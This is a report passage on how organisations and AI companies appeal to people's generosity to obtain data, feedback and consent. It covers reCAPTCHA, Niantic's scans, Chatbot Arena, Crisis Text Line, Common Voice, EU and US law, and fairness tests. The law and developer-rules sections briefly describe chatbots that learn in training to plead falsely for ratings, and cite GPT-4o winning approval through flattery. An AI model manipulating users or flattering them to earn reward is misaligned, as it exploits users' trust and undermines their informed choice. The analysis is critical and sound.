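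Google bought reCAPTCHA in September 2009. *Teaching computers to read* (von Ahn and Cathcart, 2009), which announced the purchase, said the technology would improve the scanning of books and newspapers for Google Books and Google News Archive Search. Google later tried showing visitors pictures of house numbers from Street View, and said in a statement carried by MacSurfer that it often extracted such details to improve Google Maps. Google (2014) reported that AI could read even the hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy, so typed words no longer kept programs out. The company moved towards a tick box, with picture puzzles for visitors it wasn't sure about.

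An undated Google page presents all these uses as a benefit to the world, under the heading "Help everyone, everywhere". According to the page, people who solve the puzzles help to preserve books, improve maps and build datasets for training AI. Google was candid about these uses, but it wrote the page for website owners who might install the test, and the people who solved the puzzles had no particular reason to see it.

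The appeal to help the Internet Archive seems to have been true at first. The notice that Jenny saw is harder to judge because Google had owned reCAPTCHA for more than three years by then. If Google had stopped sending out words from the Archive's books, the notice was false. If it was still sending some, the notice was true but left out Google's own projects. Ticketmaster may also have been at fault for leaving an old notice in place.

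The later picture puzzles look more like a change of purpose. Von Ahn and colleagues had suggested in passing in 2008 that a similar method might be used to label large numbers of images, but they didn't present this as a plan, and Google didn't own the system at the time.

The clearest omission is in a prompt quoted in a lawsuit against Google. Gabriela Rojas-Lozano, who had to type two words to open a Gmail account in 2014, sued the company, alleging that it had obtained free labour from her. The prompt, which her complaint reproduced, called the typing "necessary to prevent automated signups", but only one of the words served that purpose. She alleged that Google earned money from the other by transcribing text for customers such as the New York Times, and by showing advertisements to people who used Google Books and Google Maps.

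In *Rojas-Lozano v. Google, Inc*, magistrate judge Corley (2016) dismissed the suit. Rojas-Lozano had not said what she saw on her own screen, or that she would have given up a free email account if she had known about the second word. Corley also held that "Google's profit is not Plaintiff's damage", and that no reasonable consumer would expect payment for a few seconds of typing.

The point about damage is reasonable, but the other point is a poor guide to whether Google treated people fairly. Rojas-Lozano would probably have done the same thing if she had known the truth, because she couldn't get the account without typing both words. But people may want to know whom they are working for even when they can't refuse the work.

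The appeal can't have caused most of the contributions, because visitors typed the words to buy tickets or open accounts and would have done so even if the notice had been blank. Von Ahn and colleagues say that some users accepted reCAPTCHA more willingly because it served a good cause, but their evidence is a large number of admiring blog posts. The appeal may have had more influence on website owners. The American Historical Association, for example, was free to choose any test and warmly recommended reCAPTCHA.

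Some contributors who learned of Google's involvement didn't mind. Jenny mentioned its ownership and still felt good about helping other people to read books online. In Vice's *How You’re Unknowingly Translating Books Online for Google*, the writer hadn't known about the second word, but didn't much care that the labour was free because "this is a cool project". *“I’m Not a Robot,” or am I?* (Avanesi and Teurlings, 2022) is more critical. It describes reCAPTCHA in Marxist terms, as a device that gathers tiny pieces of unpaid work from across society and brings them under a company's control, and says that reCAPTCHA later became a tracking tool as well.

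Google defended itself in a 2024 statement to The Register, which *Forget security* reproduces. It said that it used people's data only to improve reCAPTCHA, and that it did not use their answers to label images because the images already had labels. That may have been accurate in 2024, but it can't be true of the years when Google advertised better maps and AI datasets as benefits of the test.

The security value of reCAPTCHA has also been questioned. *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023) studied more than 3,600 people using a version of it at a large university over 13 months, and concluded that it has "an immense cost and no security". If this is right, visitors were spending time on puzzles that no longer provided security, the only purpose the prompt had given.

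Since 2 April 2026, Google has handled reCAPTCHA data on behalf of the websites that install it. Google may use the data only to run the service and keep it secure, according to *Switching Google's role with reCAPTCHA from Data Controller to Data Processor* (Sheik, 2026). That rules out using people's answers to improve maps. Some website owners replied that they had gained legal responsibility without much control, since Google still writes the contract.

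### Landmarks filmed by Pokémon Go players

In the phone game Pokémon Go, players look for virtual creatures in real places. Its developer, Niantic, let players film landmarks that appear in the game as "PokéStops". Niantic described the scans as a way to "generate accurate, dynamic 3-D maps of real-world objects" and to help devices understand their surroundings, as quoted in Game Developer's *Niantic's new AI model may have been built by unaware Pokémon Go* (2024). Niantic has also said that the scans let it create new augmented-reality experiences, which overlay virtual objects on a view of the real world. This appeal is only mildly prosocial, because the benefit it promises is better games for everyone who plays.

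In November 2024 Niantic announced that it was using the scans to build a "large geospatial model", an AI system that would help machines, including robots, navigate the physical world. The company had data on more than 10 million locations and was receiving about a million new scans a week, according to Live Science's *Gotta Catch 'Em All*.

Live Science wrote that Pokémon Go had "covertly captured" players' data, and 404 Media titled its article *Pokémon Go Players Have Unwittingly Trained AI to Navigate the World*. Niantic replied that scanning was optional, that merely playing the game did not train AI, and that it had not sold players' personal data.

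"Unwittingly" is fairer than "covertly", which is too strong because a player had to walk up to a landmark and choose to film it. A player who films a statue for a game knows she is filming and may know the video will become part of a map, but she has little reason to think it will be used for robots.

Niantic's description was true, so if the company was at fault, it was for leaving something out or for later changing the purpose. Niantic told Game Developer that it had spent the previous five years building AI models for its positioning system, which works out where a device is from what its camera sees. Mapping was part of the plan when players made scans during those years, and Niantic's description mentioned maps. It is less clear when the company began to see robots as a market. The description referred to helping "devices", which could include robots, though most players would have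 taken the word to mean phones.

Niantic spun off its mapping business as Niantic Spatial in 2025. By March 2026 the positioning system was helping Coco's delivery robots work out where they were and which way they were facing. It is particularly useful among tall buildings, where GPS works badly. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the first version of the system used scans that players had chosen to submit, but that "no single source defines the model". The company now learns more from data that its business customers supply.

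This defence is accurate but incomplete, and it resembles the point that one person's chats hardly affect a chatbot. But it also puts contributors at a disadvantage. Once a company has mixed players' scans with billions of other images, a player who objects to a new use can't easily withdraw her scans, and the company can truthfully tell her that they hardly mattered.

In June 2026 the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported that data from Pokemon GO had helped to train military drones for Vantor, a defence company. Niantic Spatial denied this (Deschamps, 2026, *Niantic Issues Official Statement on Pokemon GO Military Drone Controversy*). By then the game no longer offered scanning.

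Even if the denial is entirely true, the report raised the kind of objection found in the American biobank survey. A scan of a statue reveals almost nothing about the player who made the scan, but she may still not want an army to use it to find targets.

### Chatbot Arena becomes a company

Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two chatbot answers, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, funded by grants and donations. In a 2025 post, LMArena, as the site was then called, explained its slogan about advancing AI by saying that better evaluations lead to better models, which mean "more reliable AI for everyone".

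The first part of that argument is sound, because developers need some way to compare models. The second is less certain, because a model can win approval through flattery without becoming more reliable, as happened with GPT-4o.

In April 2025 LMArena's founders announced that they were forming a company, which they hoped would give them the resources to improve the site. LMArena promised to "stay neutral, open, and accessible to everyone". SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025) reports the founders' assurance that no corporate interest would influence the tests. Their argument about resources is reasonable, since giving the public free access to dozens of expensive models costs a great deal and a university research group would struggle to pay for it indefinitely.

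LMArena had more than 5 million users a month by the time investors valued it at $1.7 billion, according to *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*. *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, by the research firm Sacra, puts Arena's revenue in 2026 at about $100 million a year. Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop* reports 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors by June 2026. That is roughly $10 of revenue a year per monthly visitor. The figure is crude, because Arena's software and staff also help earn that revenue, and many visitors never vote.

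In return, visitors can use leading models for free, and anyone can read the leaderboard. For many visitors this is probably a good bargain, but it differs from the one the appeal to science suggests. Someone who is happy to vote for free to help researchers might want a share if she thought of herself as working for a company worth $1.7 billion.

The founders may not have planned the later uses in 2023, and there is no sign that the original appeal was false. The main possible fault is that Arena later added other uses for the votes. Votes still help to rank models, as they did at Berkeley, but they now also feed evaluations that Arena sells to developers and help to train Arena's products for choosing which model should answer a customer's question.

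The founders announced the new company publicly, but only people who voted afterwards had a chance to find out before voting. Earlier votes had helped give the leaderboard the reputation that made a company possible. Arena can't undo that contribution, but it could tell each visitor, beside the voting buttons, that a company now sells evaluations based on votes.

In the same 2025 post, LMArena called the new version of its site "community-built", thanked users for more than 40,000 votes on the test version, and noted that they had found over 40 bugs. Software companies often pay people to find bugs, though these volunteers may have enjoyed the work and wanted nothing for it. Being thanked as a community didn't give them a say in what the company would do next.

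### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers counsel people in distress by text message. It had exchanged 219 million messages since 2013 and claimed to hold the world's largest set of mental health data, according to Becker's Hospital Review. In January 2022 Politico revealed that the charity was sharing data from these conversations with Loris, a for-profit company that the charity's founder had spun off from it. Loris made software to help customer-service staff sound more empathetic. The charity removed identifying details before sharing the data.

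Crisis Text Line said that texters had agreed to this by accepting its terms of service and privacy policy, which it said clearly stated the arrangement. People who needed help had to accept both before it would match them with a counsellor, so getting their consent didn't require any appeal to their generosity.

The charity made its moral appeal afterwards, when it defended itself by calling the relationship with Loris "a valuable way to put more empathy into the world". Kinder call centres may do some good, but almost any use of the messages could be defended in the same way, and people who text a crisis line have not offered their words to improve customer service.

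The charity also insisted that it did not commercialise "sensitive data from conversations". That claim is defensible only if a conversation about suicide stops being sensitive once names are removed. Many readers would have taken it to mean that no company was using the conversations to build products, which was false.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which later published the study of opt-out forms, had supported the charity's efforts to share scrubbed data with academic researchers. But EPIC (2022) said that commercial use of the messages "crosses an ethical line" however well the charity scrubbed them.

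Crisis Text Line quoted EPIC's description of it as "a model steward of personal data". According to The Verge's *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company* (2022), EPIC replied that the praise came from a 2018 letter based on a discussion about sharing data for academic research, not on a technical review. The charity had applied approval of one use to another, which its critics also accused it of doing with the messages.

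At first the charity accused Politico of leaving out information about its privacy policies. Vice reports that the charity ended the sharing three days after the article appeared, following a request from the Federal Communications Commission. Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices* says that the charity gave its "community's concerns" as the reason. Loris was to delete the data it had received, though this wouldn't undo anything it had already learned from the data.

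If the terms did describe the arrangement, the charity had disclosed it to anyone who read them, but not in any message that a person in crisis was likely to take in. Google's page for website owners had the same weakness. An organisation can publish all its plans and still leave contributors uninformed if it puts the information where they won't look.

### Common Voice, where anyone can use the result

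Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asks people to "donate your voice" to its Common Voice project by reading sentences aloud, and to check other people's recordings. It says companies own most collections of recorded speech, which holds back innovation. It also says these collections contain too few recordings of women, disabled people, speakers of languages other than English and several other groups, so voice technology works badly or not at all for many people.

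The same page says that people who want to build voice applications can use the recordings to train AI. A volunteer who reads it therefore learns that strangers may build products with her voice. The word "donate" is also less likely to mislead her than it was at the hospital in St Petersburg.

Mozilla releases the recordings under the CC0 licence, which lets anyone use them for any purpose without paying or asking. This makes its claims unusually easy to check. Mozilla promised to help speakers of neglected languages, and it has collected a great deal of Pashto. In the 2026 listings on Mozilla Data Collective, the Pashto recordings of people reading aloud take up about 98 gigabytes and the English ones about 88. File size doesn't show how good the recordings are or how many people made them.

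Common Voice has also changed how it distributes its recordings. In Mozilla's *Datasets, a Public API and more coming in 2025*, the team told volunteers that a new platform, Mozilla Data Collective, would "supplement, not replace" the existing project. According to Mozilla, the new platform has been the only regular source of the recordings since October 2025, and developers have to create an account and accept its terms to download them. This makes the recordings a little less open than they were when many people donated them, though it doesn't clearly break the earlier promise, because Common Voice still exists and the licence is the same.

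Companies can also profit from Common Voice, and Mozilla can't make them share their earnings or publish what they build. But no single company controls the recordings. A university, a small business in Kabul and a rival of Google can all use the same files, which makes the collection much closer to a public good than a chatbot company's store of private chats.

Openness also carries a risk for volunteers, however. Niantic Spatial can refuse to work with an army, and Crisis Text Line could stop sending messages to Loris, but Mozilla has given up such control over copies already downloaded. A volunteer who would hate to see her voice train a surveillance system has more to fear from Common Voice than from a company that keeps its data private and honours a promise about their use. As an alternative, Data Collective lets groups that bring their own recordings keep ownership and decide who may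 use the data. That protects them against unwelcome uses, but fewer people can benefit from what they give.

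## What the law and the developers' own rules say

No law deals specifically with a chatbot company's appeals to conscience, but several cover parts of the problem, such as false claims, invalid consent and manipulative design. The closest description of a prosocial appeal is in *Guidelines 03/2022 on deceptive design patterns in social media platform interfaces*, which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body that brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, adopted in final form in February 2023. The guidelines explain how an interface can break the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

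### Emotional steering

One pattern in the guidelines is emotional steering, in which a company's wording or images make users feel good, safe or rewarded, or anxious, guilty or punished, in a way likely to lead them to act against their own data protection interests. In the EDPB's example, an invented social network asks new users for their location, calling them lone wolves and telling them that "sharing and connecting with others help make the world a better place".

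This request combines a prosocial appeal with an insult, and the EDPB doesn't explain how much each part matters. If the claim about a better world is enough, "Improve the model for everyone" may be emotional steering too. If the request is unfair because of the insult or the hurry of signing up, the label is probably acceptable. The definition covers only "highly" positive or negative presentations, which suggests that a bland label on a settings page would not count.

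The EDPB's consultation draft, *Guidelines 3/2022 on Dark patterns in social media platform interfaces* (2022), didn't mention feeling rewarded or punished. The final version added both, along with a warning that steering can work better when a platform uses data it has collected about its users. That warning applies even more to a chatbot that knows, for example, that a user's mother is ill.

Botes, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) complained in *Feedback to the Guidelines 3/2022* that the draft gave no measurable threshold between persuasion and manipulation. They pointed out that designers routinely appeal to emotion, and proposed making such appeals unlawful when they are misleading or deceptive. They also suggested that regulators could identify a design as a dark pattern if it misled a significant minority of people in a user study. Both ideas would work well against exaggerated claims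 about what one person's chats achieve. But a button labelled "No, I don't care about other users" misleads nobody about the data, so a rule limited to deception would probably allow it.

Botes and colleagues also asked why the guidelines covered only social media. The guidelines interpret the GDPR, which also applies to chatbot companies that handle Europeans' personal data, but a regulator would have to argue by analogy to apply the guidelines to chatbots. *Typology of deceptive patterns practices* (2026), a summary from the French regulator CNIL, repeats the definition of emotional steering and is also limited to social media.

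### Consent, and how companies do without it

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Consent is freely given only if people can refuse or withdraw it without being penalized. A company that relied on consent would therefore find it hard to defend taking away a user's saved chats, as Gemini does when she turns off "Keep Activity". Consent is specific only if people can agree to one purpose without agreeing to unrelated ones, which is difficult when a single switch covers training, abuse detection and product planning. For consent to be informed, people must know who wants the data and why.

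Unambiguous consent requires some positive action. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Planet49, a lottery website that had ticked the consent box for cookies in advance. People must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

The main risk of an appeal to duty is that consent won't be freely given. The European Data Protection Board warns that users who feel obliged to provide data, when they don't have to, may not be exercising their free will. It was discussing pushy requests for users to describe themselves, not appeals to moral duty, so the warning doesn't rule out every request to "do your part". But a company that used those words would have to make it very clear that sharing was optional.

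If a switch that allows training on a person's data is on by default, leaving it on doesn't count as valid consent. Companies with such switches therefore need another legal basis, usually legitimate interest, which OpenAI cites for model training in its European privacy policy. To rely on it, a company must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it. Those people can object, and turning off the training switch is one way to do so.

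The conditions for consent then no longer apply, but the company must still treat people fairly and explain what it is doing. According to the EDPB's draft, emotional steering may breach the GDPR's rules on fairness, clear information and the exercise of people's rights, as well as those on consent. A label that made objecting feel selfish could therefore be unlawful even if the company never needed consent.

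When a company relies on legitimate interest to train on chats, the GDPR lets it count the interests of third parties, so the benefit to other users can help justify the training. A company can print "for everyone" beside a switch without evidence of that benefit, but if it uses the benefit as a legal justification, it should be able to show a regulator that the chats improve safety or accuracy and that it couldn't get the same improvement with less personal data.

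European authorities have been fairly receptive to legitimate interest as a basis for AI training. In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB accepted that legitimate interest can justify developing AI models, depending on the case. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, partly because users could object. Training on private chats is harder to justify, since people don't write them for the public. Many users also discuss their health with chatbots, and under the GDPR a company generally needs explicit consent or a special exception to use health data.

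The law may soon become more favourable to companies. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. It would amend the GDPR to state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop AI, subject to safeguards that include an unconditional right to object. National governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they want to keep the current definition of personal data and make AI training simpler. Rudl (2026) is more critical in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection").

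The governments still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. If the change becomes law, companies will have less reason to ask Europeans for consent, and the wording beside an opt-out will matter more because objecting will be users' main protection.

### Rules for data altruism

The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 covers organisations that ask people to share data for the common good. It calls this sharing data altruism, and its examples of suitable purposes include healthcare, fighting climate change and scientific research. Organisations can register if they are non-profit, pursue aims of general interest and are legally independent of any for-profit business. Once registered, they may use an official EU label.

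A registered organisation must tell people what their data is for before using it, and must make it easy to withdraw consent. It may use the data only for the purposes people agreed to, and it may not use misleading marketing to solicit data. Of these rules, the ban on misleading marketing is aimed most directly at dishonest prosocial appeals. It would forbid claiming that one person's chats will protect thousands, and probably also a request that looked like research but hid a commercial purpose. The ban doesn't mention guilt, so an insulting but truthful request might be allowed.

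The rules apply only to organisations that choose to register. A commercial chatbot company can't register, so the rules don't apply when it describes sharing chats as a gift to everyone. A non-profit must also be legally independent to register, a requirement meant to prevent arrangements like the one between Crisis Text Line and Loris.

*The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis*, from the European digital rights network EDRi, says the data altruism scheme was meant to encourage sharing while preserving safeguards. The Digital Omnibus would repeal the Data Governance Act and move a shorter version of the altruism rules into the Data Act. In a position paper, EDRi (2026) warns that this would leave "a lighter trust architecture" for data altruism. Low registration and the difficulty small charities have with paperwork are reasons for lighter rules, but a ban on misleading marketing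 puts almost no burden on an honest charity. The 2022 rules remain in force until Parliament and the governments agree on a final text.

### The AI Act's harm threshold

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator has to establish every element of the ban. The table shows how those elements apply to a "help everyone" switch and to the invented chatbot that learns to falsely tell lonely users that other people are counting on their feedback.

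| Element of the ban | "Help everyone" switch | Chatbot that pleads for ratings |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system uses the technique | No, if staff wrote the label | Yes |
| The technique is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Doubtful if the claim is true | Probably, because the claim is false |
| It aims to distort behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing an informed decision | Hard to show | Possible |
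| It leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made | Not for those who never read it | Probably, for some users |
| It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Very unlikely | Unlikely for a single rating |

The switch probably doesn't meet the ban's first element, which covers techniques that an AI system uses, not everything on an AI company's website. Even if a chatbot read the label aloud, the harm would be too small for the ban to apply. The ban also covers harm to groups, which might support adding together the privacy losses of millions of users, but a slight loss for each person is very different from the serious physical, psychological or financial harm that the ban is mainly meant to prevent.

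The pleading chatbot is a closer case. The ban covers distortion that is only an effect of the system, even though the word "purposefully" seems to require intent. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines recognise that a model may learn manipulative techniques in training without its developer intending it. The chatbot would still have to do significant harm for the ban to apply. If it led someone to reveal an abusive partner's secrets, and the partner found out, the harm could be severe, but it would be hard to trace to one sentence about helping others.

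Krook sees a similar gap for chatbots that people use for emotional support. The Act covers significant harm that builds up over time, but he doubts that it will prevent the damage from months of conversations that each seem insignificant. Lawmakers could also ban guilt-shaming by name, without requiring proof of significant harm. Parliament and governments took this approach in May 2026, when they provisionally agreed to amend the Act. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that the deal included a ban on "nudifier" apps, which create fake nude images.

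### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

Consumer law is better suited than the AI Act to small harms. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids businesses to mislead people or pressure them unduly, and lists some practices that are always unfair. One is giving the false impression of not acting for business purposes, which could matter for a company that makes a commercial request look like research or charity. Another is telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be at risk unless they buy something. This is banned even when the claim is true, so EU law already forbids one kind of truthful appeal to guilt. But the ban covers purchases, and wouldn't directly apply to a free user's decision about whether to share her chats.

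In 2018 Italy's competition authority used the directive to fine Facebook €10 million. Half of the fine was for telling people that the service was free without making clear at sign-up that the company would use their data commercially. The courts upheld that half but annulled the other, which concerned settings that Facebook had selected in advance. The case involved no appeal to others' benefit, but it suggests that leaving the commercial purpose out of a request can be unlawful, even if many users would have guessed it.

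The Digital Services Act also bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate people. But the ban applies only to online platforms, which publish material from their users, and it excludes practices that the GDPR or the 2005 directive already covers.

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every EU country and add nearly twenty obligations. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) says the package would ban dark patterns, such as false claims that a product has almost sold out, and allow fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), Sibony, Esposito and colleagues welcome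 many of its ideas but think the text needs clarifying, and they leave open whether it will protect people who deal with AI agents.

Parliament and national governments had not taken positions when the proposal appeared, so it is not yet binding. Even if it passes, regulators may struggle to apply its ban on design tricks that push people into decisions they might not otherwise make. When a setting is already switched on, most of the pressure comes from the default, and only an experiment could show how much the words "for everyone" add.

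### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the rules depend largely on the state. California's privacy law defines consent in nearly the same words as the GDPR, and adds that agreement obtained through dark patterns is not consent. Under the state's regulations, requests for consent must be easy to understand and use. The choices must also be symmetrical, meaning that the more private option can't take longer or be harder to choose than the less private one. A design can count as a dark pattern whatever the company intended.

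A 2022 draft of the California regulations banned wording that "guilts or shames" people into a choice. The final version dropped this ban but kept a broader rule against designs that interfere with people's ability to choose. A shaming button might still break that rule, but regulators would have to show that it interferes with choice. The consent rules also have limited reach, because California often lets a company use its customers' data without consent if the customers would reasonably expect that use.

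Colorado's rules address such appeals more directly. One of their examples of emotional manipulation is a consent request in which people agree by saying they want to help endangered species and refuse by saying they don't care about animals. In another, an app says it helps save lives when it asks to use sensitive data for targeted advertising. The rules treat this as manipulative if the advertising isn't essential to the life-saving function. The same reasoning would count against a chatbot company that spoke of protecting people from scams but wanted users' chats mainly to improve a paid product. Colorado generally requires consent for sensitive data, including health data, but not for every use of a chat.

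At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices. It has to show that a claim or omission is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and that it matters to their decision. It did this with Everalbum, a photo app that had said it wouldn't use facial recognition unless users turned it on, when it was on by default for most of them. In 2021 the FTC ordered the company to delete the models it had built with users' photos, along with the photos of users who had closed their accounts. A similar order could partly solve the problem that chatbot users can't remove their chats from an already trained model.

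The FTC has also acted against a button that made refusal sound foolish. People who didn't want Amazon's Prime subscription had to click "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Under a $2.5 billion settlement in September 2025, Amazon had to replace this with a clear way to decline. The case is only an indirect precedent for buttons that make refusal sound selfish, because Amazon's wording appealed to self-interest and the case was mainly about enrolling people without their consent and making it hard to cancel.

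American charity law shows how courts might treat what a request leaves out. In 2003 the Supreme Court heard a case about fundraisers who kept 85% of the money they collected for a veterans' charity. It held that a state could sue them for fraud if they had falsely told donors that a significant share would go to veterans, but that merely failing to volunteer their fee was not fraud. By that reasoning, a chatbot company that promised to use chats for safety and didn't would face more legal risk than one that never mentioned its commercial uses. But charity donors and company customers may have different expectations, and the FTC can treat some omissions as deceptive.

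There is no known decision from 2025 or 2026, in Europe or the United States, on whether an AI company's prosocial appeal for data, feedback or consent was lawful. The Amazon settlement concerned a different kind of appeal, and the Cologne court considered Meta's use of data, not its wording. Regulators may think such appeals are harmless, but they may also have more urgent cases, since a default setting or a false promise of privacy is easier to prove than that an appeal made users feel slightly guilty.

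### What developers require of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules on how their chatbots may influence people. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 allows appeals to emotion or self-interest only if they are accurate and relevant. Claude may not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reasoning. Under the constitution, it is a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was trying to influence them, or would expect them to be upset to find out. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does, but they can't direct it to manipulate users against their interests, for example with false urgency.

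These rules combine two of the philosophical accounts of manipulation. The accuracy and relevance requirement resembles Noggle's ideals for beliefs and emotions, and the disclosure test resembles the worry about hidden influence. Together they would allow Claude to describe a real fraud victim whose case exposed a flaw, but not to say, "If you rate this answer, I can do better for the next person going through a divorce," because one rating makes no noticeable difference.

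In its *Model Spec* (October 2025), OpenAI commits not to let its models be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. The rules for the models forbid them to steer users towards an agenda of their own, including by concealing relevant facts, or to adopt gathering data or earning revenue for OpenAI as a goal of their own. ChatGPT would therefore break the rules if it began pleading for ratings because training had rewarded it for doing so. OpenAI could still instruct ChatGPT to ask for ratings, since its instructions outrank those of developers and users, but not to manipulate people into giving them.

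Anthropic's rules give more guidance on what makes an appeal to emotion acceptable, and OpenAI's are more explicit about models that seek data for themselves. Neither document is evidence of how the chatbots behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

Both documents also apply only to models' behavior, so they don't cover what employees write on a settings page. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a formal framework for "model behavior". But a company that thinks its chatbot should not mislead or pressure users has little reason to hold its own interface to a lower standard.

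By that standard, the ChatGPT and Claude labels themselves do fairly well, since they are broadly accurate and use little emotion. Anthropic's appeal to fighting scams was also relevant, though it left out the exception for flagged chats.

The companies do worse at telling users what they need to know. If ChatGPT invited a user who had opted out of training to click the thumbs-down, without mentioning that this overrides her opt-out, it would conceal a fact that matters to her decision. The button has much the same effect when the explanation is on a help page, and Claude's thumbs buttons have a similar problem. Many users would probably be upset to learn afterwards how much they had shared with one click, which is the warning sign in Anthropic's own test.

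Defaults are also hard to reconcile with these rules. If Claude asked a user whether Anthropic could train on her chats, and took her silence or a hurried "OK" as agreement, it would not respect her ability to decide. Anthropic's 2025 pop-up had the training switch already on, so the company could also treat a hurried click as agreement.

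## Criteria for telling a fair request from moral pressure

UK charities already have rules about many of the problems found in chatbot companies' requests. The Fundraising Regulator's *Code of Fundraising Practice* (2025) forbids undue pressure and exaggerated claims, and tells people who collect money not to try to make donors feel guilty. The code isn't legally binding, but the regulator investigates complaints and usually publishes its findings when a charity has broken the rules. The code covers fundraising for charities and other good causes, so it doesn't apply to a company that asks for chats to improve its own product.

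Some of the seven tests below come from these rules, adapted to requests for data, feedback and consent. The others draw on research ethics, privacy law, data donation projects and Christakis's advice to chatbot companies. The selection is original to this report, as are the judgements about which failures are enough on their own to make a request illegitimate.

| Test | Question | Illegitimate on its own | Only counts against the request |
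|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Is the claimed benefit real, and does this contribution serve it? | A false or unsupported claim | A true claim that is vague about how much good it does |
| Gain | Does the asker say what it gets? | Presenting a business request as research or charity | Not mentioning a profit that most people would assume |
| Weight | Does the moral language fit the actual duty? | Nothing | Talk of duty where there is only a chance to help |
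| Facts | Are storage times, human readers and later uses shown beside the appeal? | Hiding a fact that would change many people's answer | Leaving a minor fact on a help page |
| Refusal | Is refusing as easy as agreeing, free of blame, and final? | An insult, a penalty, or a refusal that the asker later overrides | An extra click, or a switch that starts in the "on" position |
| Moment | Does the request avoid times of distress or dependence? | Using distress or dependence that the asker knows about | Bad timing by accident |
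| Purpose | Is the purpose binding, with a way to withdraw and a report back? | Use for a purpose that the request ruled out | No report back, or withdrawal that covers only future use |

In most of the failures in the third column, people agreed to something other than what they got or couldn't freely refuse. The column also includes insults because a company has no good reason to use an insulting button when a plain one is just as easy to make. The failures in the last column may be innocent, and a company can often fix them by adding a sentence.

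### Where the tests come from

Under the fundraising code, a charity needs appropriate evidence for any claim that people are likely to take literally, even if the charity only implies it. By the same standard, a chatbot company would need evidence that shared chats bring the promised benefit, and would have to use the user's chats for that purpose. The claim "Shared chats help us fix mistakes" passes if staff can point to mistakes they found this way.

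Paid fundraisers in Great Britain must tell people what they will earn from an appeal, or give their best estimate, before taking any money. A chatbot company can't easily put a price on one person's chats, but it can say that it uses them to build products it sells.

The weight test comes from the biobank debate, in which even defenders of a duty to take part usually tied it to benefits that everyone could share. Because people disagree about that duty, a request can misjudge it and still be fair. Many people also feel such a duty without prompting. *Giving something back*, a review of research on public attitudes in the UK and Ireland, found widespread willingness to share patient records for the common good, and suggests that people feel morally obliged to help each other. But their support for actual schemes was rarely unconditional, and an asker who appeals to their sense of duty should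 expect to meet their conditions too.

Fundraisers must not let people think they are making a single gift when the charity wants regular ones. People can make a similar mistake about a switch that lets a company train AI on their chats, because it covers every conversation until they turn it off. The company should say so beside the switch, along with how long it stores chats and whether staff may read them. A link to a privacy policy isn't enough. Wildemann and Ambach cite an estimate that reading every policy a person encounters would take about 76 working days a year.

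Street fundraisers may walk no more than three steps beside someone who hasn't stopped, and all fundraisers must end a conversation when asked. Likewise, a chatbot that has been told "no" should not rephrase the request and try again half an hour later. Where European and Californian privacy rules require consent, they also support making refusal as easy as agreement.

Under the code, street fundraisers must avoid people who are queuing or working, and a pop-up that interrupts someone's work is a similar intrusion. The code also forbids exploiting a person's trust, lack of knowledge or apparent need for care. The Fundraising Regulator notes in its guidance that anyone can become vulnerable, for example through difficult life events. A chatbot may know more about such events than a doorstep fundraiser does, for example when a user has spent the past hour discussing her father's recent death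 with it.

If a charity discovers that a donor couldn't make an informed decision, it must return the gift. A chatbot company can do something similar by deleting a user's chat, but only before training on it.

A charity that collects for a particular purpose must explain in advance what it will do if it raises too much or too little. An AI company could similarly promise, "We will ask you again before using your chats for anything else." This would have helped in several of the cases where organisations found new uses for old contributions. A passage in *Chapter IV*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's collection of texts on the EU's data altruism rules, calls for ways to withdraw or change consent at any time and to stay informed about how the data is used.

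### What data donation projects already do

Academic researchers don't run the chatbots, so they usually have to ask people for the chats they want to study. In a typical project, participants request a copy of their data from the company that holds it, as European law entitles them to do, and give it to the researchers. *Best practices for studies using digital data donation* (2025) calls this an "innovative and ethical approach". *Digital data donations* (2022) names protecting privacy, extracting meaningful data and securing users' control as the core principles for such projects. None of these directly limits moral pressure, though securing users' control comes closest.

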